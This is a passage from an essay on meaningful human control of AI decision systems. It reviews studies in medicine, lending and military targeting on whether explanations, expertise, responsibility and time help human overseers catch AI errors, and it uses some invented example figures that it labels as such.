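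Some of this has entered the diplomatic talks on weapons. A 2025 draft by the UN expert group, quoted by Wood, would have required the effects of autonomous weapons to be "explainable to those responsible for their use", who can include commanders and planners as well as operators. The final 2026 text dropped this requirement. In September 2025, 42 states had called for meaningful human control in a joint statement, according to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army. Its article treats this as a legal proposal with consequences for procurement, training and authorisation, which an army settles before an operator sees a target.

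### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the relevant reasons often do not favour one course of action, although tracking seems to assume that they do. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better. The careers are not exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary for lawyers would not settle the choice. More information might not help, since there may be no common unit for measuring the two lives.

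Kozlovski's military example is a mutiny by soldiers who have not received their pay. Their commanding officer has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation, in deciding whether to negotiate or punish. A programmer could give each consideration a number and have software add them up, but would have to make up the numbers.

Kozlovski examines three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track. Under the first, the system tracks only good reasons and ignores people's other motives. The second fixes in advance the range of reasons the system may consider. Both can leave several good reasons that support different actions. The third ranks reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour, so that a car may let its owner drive manually but take over again to avoid a collision. He objects that this ranking requires a scale for comparing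 the reasons, which may not exist.

The objection has less force when software answers a factual question, such as whether a mass is a tumour. It matters more for treatment, as when a patient must choose between an operation that would bring a longer life with severe pain and a shorter life without pain. A weaker version of tracking could handle this case by having software leave out the options that the reasons clearly exclude and letting the patient and doctor choose from the rest. Kozlovski considers a similar proposal, that systems should make no recommendation in such cases, but warns that they might be of little use if such cases are common. Sometimes an institution also has to choose, as when two patients need the same donated organ.

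Tracing is also harder in the organ case. Suppose software recommends patient A although the reasons do not favour A over B. The doctor can check that the recommendation does not rest on something unacceptable, such as race, and Kozlovski grants that this may be enough to make her accountable for following it. But if B's family asks why A received the organ, she cannot just reply that A is younger, because other facts favoured B. She would have to know how the system weighs age against those facts. If she doesn't know, she may also hesitate to contest the recommendation, which makes the decision less her own.

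This is a problem for Baum and colleagues' proposal to give the evaluator the reasons for each output, but it supports explanation across the organisation. Somebody chose the weight given to age, which is not a fact about A and B, or chose the data from which the software learned it. The doctor can defend the recommendation only if whoever made that choice has explained and justified it to her.

### Whether shared responsibility is anybody's

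When control is spread across an organisation, it is easy for everyone to assume that somebody else has it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to decide when to use it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A responsibility gap remains even though nobody has bad intentions and all the necessary knowledge exists somewhere in the organisation. Kozlovski mentions the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The test driver, the engineers, the company and the legislators who allowed the car on the road were all candidates for blame, but none of them clearly had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires.

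The reply is that tracing requires at least one person to have both the programmers' knowledge and the commanders' sense of responsibility, so an organisation cannot add up the partial understanding of different people. An army that wants to keep control therefore has to train commanders in what the weapon cannot do, and check that they are able and willing to act on that knowledge. It has to do this before the weapon is in use, because tracing is meant to ensure there is someone who can prevent harm as well as someone to blame for it.

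Saxon's list suggests that such a person would be hard to find. A general cannot personally verify that a weapon's software is secure against tampering. Like the pilot, she can rely on specialists if she knows which questions they have answered and has good grounds to trust them. Other people in the organisation remain responsible for their own parts, so a developer who conceals a known fault cannot use the general's approval as an excuse.

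Davidovic allows that even an arbitrary assignment of control may sometimes serve the purpose of responsibility, as long as it is clear. Such an assignment may be enough to decide who pays compensation. But it does not satisfy tracing if the person named has never seen the test results, and it could leave the blame with a front-line operator who had little power over the outcome.

Explanations alone cannot fix such an arrangement. In a later passage that Kozlovski quotes, Santoni de Sio writes that explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. If the head of radiology had a perfect explanation of why the software was missing tumours but needed a purchasing committee's approval to switch it off, the software would keep missing them until the committee approved.

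## Whether explanations help people catch the machine's errors

A radiologist may have full authority to overrule the tumour software and still not know when she should. Robbins, and Baum and colleagues, want her to have explanations so that she can reject outputs based on bad reasons and keep the rest. Ghassemi and other sceptics expect an explanation to reassure her even when the software is wrong. Researchers can test these expectations by giving some evaluators the output with an explanation and others only the output, then comparing how the two groups handle wrong outputs.

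### What the experiments need to measure

People rely on a system appropriately to the extent that they avoid both over-reliance, which is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct ones. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly distinguish reliance, which is observable behaviour, from trust, which they see no distinct way to measure. A doctor may say on a questionnaire that she trusts the software and then overrule it, or she may distrust it but follow it because she is tired.

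One way to observe reliance is to let a doctor answer alone, show her the software's answer and see whether she switches. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two measures of this kind, which they take from Schemmer and colleagues:

- Adoption of correct advice is the share of cases in which the doctor switched to the software's answer, out of those in which she was wrong at first and the software was right.
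- Resistance to wrong advice is the share in which she kept her own answer, out of those in which she was right at first and the software was wrong.

A doctor who always deferred to the software would score 100 per cent on adoption and zero on resistance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. If explanations worked as Robbins hopes, they would raise resistance without lowering adoption.

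Many studies report only how often people were right in the end, which can hide a loss of control. Suppose a radiologist has to say whether each of 200 scans shows a tumour, and the software is right about 180 of them. Since there are only two possible answers, she is correct whenever she accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one. These invented figures compare her decisions with and without explanations:

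| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 180 | 170 | 178 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Errors caught, of 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, of 200 | 176 | 180 |

With explanations, her accuracy rises from 88 to 90 per cent, but the share of the software's errors she catches falls from 30 to 10 per cent. She corrects two of the software's mistakes and adds two of her own, so the hospital would get the same 180 correct decisions if the software decided alone.

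A hospital that cared only about these 200 scans could reasonably prefer the explanations, which prevent four mistakes. But it also employs her in case the software gets worse, for example after a change of scanner. If the software were wrong about 60 of the 200 scans, and her rates of accepting right and wrong outputs did not change, she would make about 150 correct decisions without explanations and 144 with them.

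### Heat maps and other markings

Early results gave the sceptics some support. Chanda and colleagues cite studies, including Bansal and colleagues (2021), indicating that explanations can make people rely on a system more without improving their decisions, and can make them more likely to defer to it when its recommendation is wrong.

In a 2023 study in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations helped clinicians catch the errors of a deliberately biased model. The figures here come from McKnight's Senior Living, a trade news outlet. Clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time by themselves. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, and the difference that explanations made was not statistically significant. Most of the loss in accuracy remained even though the model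 had a systematic fault for clinicians to find.

Heat maps have not been much better at helping people catch errors. According to Chanda and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, such explanations made radiologists defer sooner to an AI's diagnosis, whether it was correct or not. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammography published in 2023, found that radiologists were right 78 per cent of the time when they consulted a correct suggestion and wrong 72 per cent of the time when they consulted an incorrect one. The radiologists often looked at the heat map, in many cases before the suggestion itself, but the experimental groups did not differ significantly in their errors.

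*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that dermatologists diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave explanations. They were not significantly more accurate than with a system that gave none. A later eye-tracking study by the same research group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did report an improvement in accuracy. Even a real gain in accuracy could come from dermatologists accepting more correct outputs, as in the invented figures.

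Some studies could not have detected over-reliance because participants had no errors to catch. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 experiment, physicians reviewed eight cases with or without markings on the X-ray. All the advice was correct, so a physician who agreed with everything would have had a perfect score. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 people a video in which a chatbot diagnosed migraine or temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries. They varied the explanation and measured participants' trust.

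The results are mixed. A 2025 review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found 13 clinical studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The review also describes two studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice. The arguments of Robbins and of Baum and colleagues depend on explanations having this effect, which they evidently sometimes do. But lower trust does not establish that the clinicians rejected the advice.

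### Fluent reasons for a wrong answer

Doctors have to work out for themselves what a heat map means. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, instead write out their reasons in sentences. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes 2026 meta-analyses in which doctors who used these models did better on average than doctors without them on several measures of diagnosis, though the results vary a lot and publication bias is a substantial risk. The paper also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which written explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

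Agreeing with the machine more often can be good. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, studied 50 physicians who diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent for physicians with access and 74 for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access apparently relied on it too little, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to follow it more often would probably have raised their scores. Researchers can distinguish persuasion from better judgment in such a trial only if the model is sometimes wrong.

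Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial with deliberate errors in the AI's recommendations. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle, but a trained doctor should have been able to recognise them.

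*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the other. Participants did not have to use the recommendations, but about 70 per cent in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

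The trial shows that wrong advice misleads trained doctors even when they are free to ignore it. But it doesn't show how much the written reasons contributed, because no group received the recommendations without them. Wrong suggestions can mislead people badly even without written reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists at every level of experience rated far fewer mammograms correctly after seeing a wrong category supposedly suggested by a new AI product.

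Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, make the comparison missing from the Pakistani trial. They had 623 people without medical training each judge whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Its prediction came with one of four things, chosen at random: only a confidence score, a heat map, similar images with the same label, or reasons written by a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy from people's unaided answers, in percentage points.

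| What people saw with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These results follow the same pattern as the invented figures for the radiologist. Written reasons improved overall accuracy the most, but they also did the most harm when the AI was wrong, and the extra harm compared with a bare prediction was statistically significant. They helped most overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same size, a bare prediction would have helped people more once the AI was wrong in more than about 42 per cent of cases.

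Xu and colleagues also found that people were bad at telling strong reasons from weak ones. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written reasons had the clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images among the explanations rated poor. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and the written reason was that its two halves did not match. This is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so the reason looked sound to someone who did not know that harmless moles can have it too.

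In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians viewed photographs of a wide range of skin diseases and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. However, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without help, so they had few correct answers to abandon and the experiment could not have measured much over-reliance. Written reasons also improved their accuracy least, although the difference from a bare prediction was not significant. But the reasons brought the physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy, which could help them decide when to get a second opinion.

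The best recent evidence in favour of written reasons comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. Each of the other three saw one kind of GPT-4 output, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

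Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures give this only limited support. Radiologists who saw these reasons followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation did so 30.6 per cent of the time when any explanation given contained errors, and 25.0 per cent when it did not. Step-by-step reasons therefore helped radiologists catch no more errors than a nearly bare diagnosis did, though many more than the list of five diagnoses did. Radiologists who saw the list followed its first entry in 80.0 per cent of cases when both that diagnosis and its justification were wrong.

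The gain in accuracy must then have come mainly from cases where GPT-4 was right. Radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis at least 90 per cent of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons, and somewhat less often without them. GPT-4 was also right in 80 per cent of cases when it had to reason step by step, compared with 75 per cent when it did not, so the radiologists received better advice as well as more explanation. A statistical analysis still favoured step-by-step reasons after adjusting for the quality of the advice. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this removed the cases where the model's help made the biggest difference.

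### When the evidence only seems to support the answer

Some systems cite sources for their answers, which ought to make errors easier to catch because a doctor can read the source. Chanda and colleagues built one called CORA, which searches guidelines and textbooks on skin disease and cites the passages it relied on. They tested it with 46 physicians from 21 countries, who answered 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

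Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 110 cases a physician replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and in 23 cases a right answer with a wrong one. Adoption of correct advice was 64.3 per cent and resistance to wrong advice 64.6 per cent, so the physicians clearly did not just do as the system suggested. But both rates depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to |
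|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When CORA was wrong, no passage could have shown that its answer was right. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians were often reading text that covered the right disease or drug but lacked the specific evidence needed to settle the question. They think such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

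This interpretation is plausible but the study does not prove it. The figures for resistance come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations seemed supportive, and the physicians judged them after seeing the answer. A physician who already suspected she had made a mistake may have been more likely both to find support in the passage and to switch. The study also had no group without citations, so it cannot show how many of CORA's errors physicians would have caught with the answer alone. The 92 per cent figure doesn't show this either, because those physicians had read the citations and found them unsupportive, which may have helped them to resist.

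*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a 2026 paper on step-by-step reasoning, concludes from the clinical research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily making them better at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect. The recent trials fit this conclusion. When given written reasons, lay people caught fewer errors, and radiologists caught about as many as they did with little or no explanation. Developers have since released models more accurate than most of those in the trials. People who use these models will see fewer errors, but that is no reason to expect them to catch a larger share of the errors that remain.

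Doctors at work may also behave differently from doctors in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. Physicians who had a chatbot's help wrote notes that did not differ detectably from those of physicians without it, so they were probably not just copying its assessments. But the chatbot's output contained no planted errors, so the trial could not show how many the physicians would have caught.

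### When checking costs less than starting again

One account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps people catch errors when checking it takes less effort than doing the task again. Solving a large maze can take an hour, but anyone can check a marked route in a minute by seeing whether the line crosses a wall. An explanation that is this easy to check gives people a practical alternative to trusting the answer.

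*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, provides some indirect support. It reports that people tend to defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify independently, and that explanations do not consistently reduce this tendency.

Suppose the radiologist with forty scans to read before lunch has 80 minutes, a full reading takes six minutes, and the software is wrong about two of the scans. Without a quicker method, she can fully read 13 scans, about a third of the total, and will probably miss at least one of the errors. If an explanation lets her check an output in one minute, she can check all forty and still have time to read six doubtful scans in full. If checking an explanation takes five minutes, she can check only 16 scans, which is little better than reading 13 in full.

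A fast check is useless, however, if wrong outputs pass it as easily as right ones. People can read a paragraph of fluent reasons in seconds without checking any of them. The person looking at the unusual mole could confirm that its two halves did not match, but this told her almost nothing about whether the AI was right. To check the diagnosis, she would have needed to know how often harmless moles look like that. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his university department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that the explanation may become part of the evidence that convinces a less experienced user.

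The same explanation can help people catch one type of error but not another. If the tumour software raises a false alarm, its heat map shows the radiologist where to look, and she may quickly recognise an old surgical scar. If the software misses a tumour, the heat map has no suspicious region to highlight. She can find the tumour only by reading the whole scan, which the software was supposed to save her from doing. A hospital that tested heat maps only on false alarms would overestimate how much they help.

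In a loan decision, the file may make both types of error easy to check for. A loan officer who learns that a debt of £200 a month tipped the decision can ask the applicant whether she still owes it. That takes a phone call, whereas assessing her credit risk from scratch could take all afternoon. But if the explanation is a combination of forty spending habits, the officer would need a statistical study to find out whether it predicts default.

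A follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that people catch more errors when they know where to direct their effort. In this 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

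The traffic light showed physicians which recommendations deserved a closer look without explaining the diagnosis, so they did not need to examine all six with equal care. The trial cannot separate the light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure, and the approach would fail if the other three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. Still, a warning about a particular output did some of what people usually expect an explanation to do, with much less effort from the reader.

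The account fits most of these results, but none of the trials tested it by making the same explanation easier or harder to check. It also does not easily explain the results for radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons. They had the training to check each step against the scan, but still followed wrong diagnoses about as often as colleagues who had little or nothing to check. Checking all the steps may have taken as long as making the diagnosis, or the radiologists may have read the reasons without checking them. We cannot tell which from Spitzer and colleagues' figures.

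### The experiment that would settle it

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that separately varies the correctness of the advice and the quality of the evidence. Researchers would pair right and wrong recommendations with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, or with no passages. No evidence can establish that a wrong recommendation is right, so the passages supporting wrong recommendations would have to be accurate but incomplete.

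To settle the dispute between Robbins and the sceptics, the experiment would also have to give every group the same recommendations, which Spitzer and colleagues did not do. One group would see only the recommendation. Another would think again without new information, because doctors may correct some mistakes just by looking again. The researchers would report how often people accepted right recommendations, how often they accepted wrong ones, and how long they took. Xu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design, but it tested lay people. In a hospital, doctors have to catch the errors, and they would need cases that they can often solve by themselves.

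Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose explanations substantially raised the share of errors that doctors catch, from 30 to 45 per cent. Researchers would need about 160 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard, and more if each doctor judges several cases. If the software is wrong in one case out of ten, that means at least 1,600 cases per group. Researchers can use fewer cases if they plant errors, as Qazi and colleagues did, but a doctor who sees an error in every second case may become more suspicious than one whose software is nearly always right.

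If doctors with explanations rejected more of the wrong recommendations and kept accepting the right ones, Robbins and Baum et al. would have the evidence they need. If doctors accepted more of both, the explanations would be persuading them without helping them tell right from wrong. A hospital might still want explanations for software that is rarely wrong, but it could not claim that they keep the doctor in control. If the benefit appeared only with evidence that doctors could check quickly, the time needed for checking would deserve more attention than whether an explanation is provided.

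The result would also need confirmation in ordinary practice. Most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, which makes some errors easier to catch, but she has less time and more interruptions.

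None of the experiments described here involved military targeting, and Stumpf and colleagues' worked examples of how to design such studies come from medicine and hiring. An army could run a similar experiment by giving officers old intelligence about buildings whose use later became known, together with right and wrong nominations. The time and effort needed to check a nomination would probably matter a great deal. An officer with thirty seconds can check on a map whether a building contains a clinic, but not whether data from twelve phones link its visitors to an arms depot. Armed forces may have tested this themselves, but outsiders can hardly rely on unpublished results.

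## Whether the person checking needs expertise and responsibility

Many of the doctors in these experiments had the training to solve the cases but still followed wrong advice. This matters for Robbins's view, which assumes that the person who receives an explanation knows the field and is responsible for the decision. "Expertise" and "responsibility" each cover several things, and a person can easily have some of those things without the others.

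A radiologist checking software that detects tumours can recognise a surgical scar if she knows how scars and tumours look on a scan. If she also knows that this particular program often mistakes scars for tumours, she can tell when to look for one. General knowledge of machine learning, such as that a network can pick up irrelevant patterns from its training data, does not let her do either, though it might prompt her to ask the developer whose scans the network learned from.

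The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in using AI, but errors planted in ChatGPT's output still misled them. Practice with a particular system's mistakes looks more promising. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people who met a system's errors during training could become better at spotting them later. However, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies that found training does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output as a substitute for looking carefully.

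Responsibility also has several meanings. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) quotes a European ethics panel that lists causing an outcome, having to account for it, having to pay compensation, deserving praise or blame, and having the duties of a social role. The list leaves out the authority to change the outcome, which people with the duty to decide often lack. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm helps child welfare staff decide which families to investigate. The staff can override it, but Green notes that the county requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval. So the staff member has the duty to decide, the supervisor has the final say when the staff member disagrees with the algorithm, and the public may blame either of them.

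### An auditor, a clerk, an officer and a trainee

Four imaginary people show what happens when some of these elements are missing.

An outside auditor with long experience in radiology reviews a thousand of a hospital's old scans and finds that the software does badly on patients who have had brain surgery. She has no patients there and won't be blamed if a radiologist misses a tumour, but this does not make her finding less accurate. Her independence may even help, because she did not buy the software and has no reason to defend it. Sterz and colleagues describe the opposite position, in which a hiring manager has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If he can correct it only by inviting candidates who look weaker, the first duty gives him a reason to neglect the second. But the auditor cannot withdraw the software or overrule a diagnosis,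 so her expertise affects patients only if the hospital acts on her report.

A loan clerk signs the bank's refusals but knows little about credit risk. She can phone an applicant to check a debt, which takes no expertise, only the authority to correct the file. But if the software refuses a self-employed applicant because her income varied by 30 per cent over the year, the clerk cannot tell whether that is a good reason. She can still be useful if the bank lets her pass the case to a risk analyst. If it does not, her signature adds little to the decision beyond identifying a person applicants can complain about.

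Suppose an officer who approves targets knows the law and the area, can reject any building, and will answer for her mistakes. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can check 24 buildings in an eight-hour shift, but the software has nominated 200. Her power to reject a building is of little use for the other 176 unless she can also send them back unchecked. If her commander expects an answer on all 200 by the evening, she doesn't have much control, despite her expertise and responsibility.

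A trainee radiologist is still learning the field, and a supervisor usually answers for her reports. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, suggests that what she already knows may not protect her from following a wrong AI estimate. After seeing an AI's risk estimate, trainees sorted findings into the standard categories for how suspicious they look and recommended what to do next. When the estimate was wrong but the trainee had chosen the right category, she changed her recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4 per cent of cases. The opposite combination, a wrong category with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3 per cent. The study concludes that trainees often judge images independently but defer to the AI when they have to act. They may also have known less about treatment than about images.

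Expertise is therefore not enough for control, and people can catch some errors without it. They can also find faults without being open to blame, as the auditor's case shows. A checker has more need of authority and time, because without them she cannot act on what she finds.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, offer a more systematic account. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions.

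| Condition | What the person needs | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would really prevent or reduce the harm | Nothing |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to notice the risk and choose that action | Some of this knowledge |
| Self-control | The ability to choose the action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive | Nothing |
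| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing risk while giving other interests their due | Nothing |

Causal power excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, and objections that the hospital always ignores. Self-control fails if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, or if the person has not slept. Somebody with bad intentions can meet the other three conditions. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could use his knowledge and authority to overrule it whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

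On this account, the first three conditions together make up moral responsibility, and an overseer is effective if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. Responsibility in this sense is a capacity, so a hospital cannot create it by writing a name on a form. The officer with 200 buildings has a duty to decide and may face blame, but she doesn't know enough about most of the buildings for the blame to be fair.

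On this account, an explanation can do little by itself. In Sterz and colleagues' overview of factors that help or hinder oversight, features that make a system understandable improve only epistemic access. Domain expertise also improves epistemic access, and sometimes causal power. For instance, a radiologist can think of another scan that would settle the question. Training is the only factor in the overview that can help with all four conditions.

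Even for epistemic access, the overseer needs to know what state the system is in, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did, which is much more than an explanation of one output provides. Some of the explanations in the experiments made people worse at noticing errors, so an explanation meant to improve epistemic access can reduce it.

The account's weak point is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power and knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions program need different kinds of supervision. But a hospital manager could exploit this by declaring that one minute per scan is sufficient. To test that claim, the hospital would have to slip scans with known errors into the radiologists' queue and count how many they catch. Intentions are harder to test. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study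 based on design workshops, suggests that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely, but notes that designers may not be able to stop people who mean harm.

### Experience and the loss of skill

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but not always enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists as well as beginners. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a clearer difference between experience levels. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak spots that bulge from an artery in the brain, on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

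| Experience | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers lost most of their correct judgments, while the very experienced ones rated as many scans unremarkable as before. But there were only nine readers, so each row reflects the habits of a few people. The study also used false alarms, which an expert can dismiss by looking closely at the marked spot, so it does not show whether experts would have noticed an aneurysm that the AI had missed.

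Experts can also lose their skill while they use the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they began to use AI routinely, and in 22.4 per cent when they worked without it afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall, and the review does not present the study as proof of how large or lasting the effect is.

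The same review describes a randomised trial in which using AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A hospital could find more adenomas every year while its doctors become less able to check the software. The hospital would notice this loss of skill only when the software failed, or if it sometimes had them work without AI and recorded the results.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots were experts by qualification and rank, but two of the three had spent most of their flying time in highly automated Airbuses. Some analysts think lost skill was a main reason the crew failed to recover from a stall.

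In *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022), Samhammer, Roller and colleagues interviewed 14 physicians in kidney transplant care who had tried software that predicts whether a patient will lose the transplanted kidney. The physicians agreed that the attending physician is responsible for decisions. One feared that young colleagues would quickly come to rely on AI and not develop their own instincts. In a test before the interviews, the software made better predictions than the physicians. Seeing its recommendations did not improve their predictions, even though they knew the field and took responsibility for decisions.

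### Whether responsibility makes people careful

One argument for holding the evaluator responsible is that she will then check more carefully. Baum and colleagues add that blaming only the developer may not be enough, because the many companies that use its hiring software would then have little reason to look out for discrimination as long as the product stayed on the market. Dratsch similarly suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that automation bias among radiologists can decrease if they feel accountable for their own decisions.

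The effect of responsibility depends on what the person checking is accountable for. Sterz and colleagues think a duty to justify one's conduct could make people more attentive. But it could also stop them from overruling an output they know to be wrong, if they have to file a report each time and expect to have no good explanation. The paperwork in Allegheny County creates this risk because it applies only to overrides. A member of staff who follows a bad score writes nothing and can later cite the algorithm as the reason. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove the imbalance, but each case would take longer.

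In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues tested what reduces people's sense of responsibility. They had 274 members of the public supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten dangerous situations. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It left the correct action available in the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

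Participants with a single action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also thought they had known less and contributed less to the crash. There was no significant difference between people with two, four or six actions. Participants with only one action didn't hold the developer more responsible, so they assigned less responsibility overall.

Only the group with a single action made better decisions than the others. Reducing the choice from six actions to two did not measurably improve accuracy, so the safest version of the system was the one that left participants no choice between actions. They could still reject the single action, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions (about 3 per cent), probably because rejecting it could not save the drone.

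The participants were not experts, and their decisions had no real consequences. The study also measured how morally responsible they felt, which may differ from the fear of being sued. A doctor who expects a lawsuit might follow the software more often because she thinks a court will forgive an error the software also made, or less often because she knows she will have to defend the diagnosis herself.

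### What legal rules require of the reviewer

Legislators and regulators have had to write down some of these requirements. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms in government, some of which also apply to private companies. Sterz and colleagues examined the version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved in March 2024. The table compares what some of these texts require.

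| Text | What it requires of the human |
|---|---|
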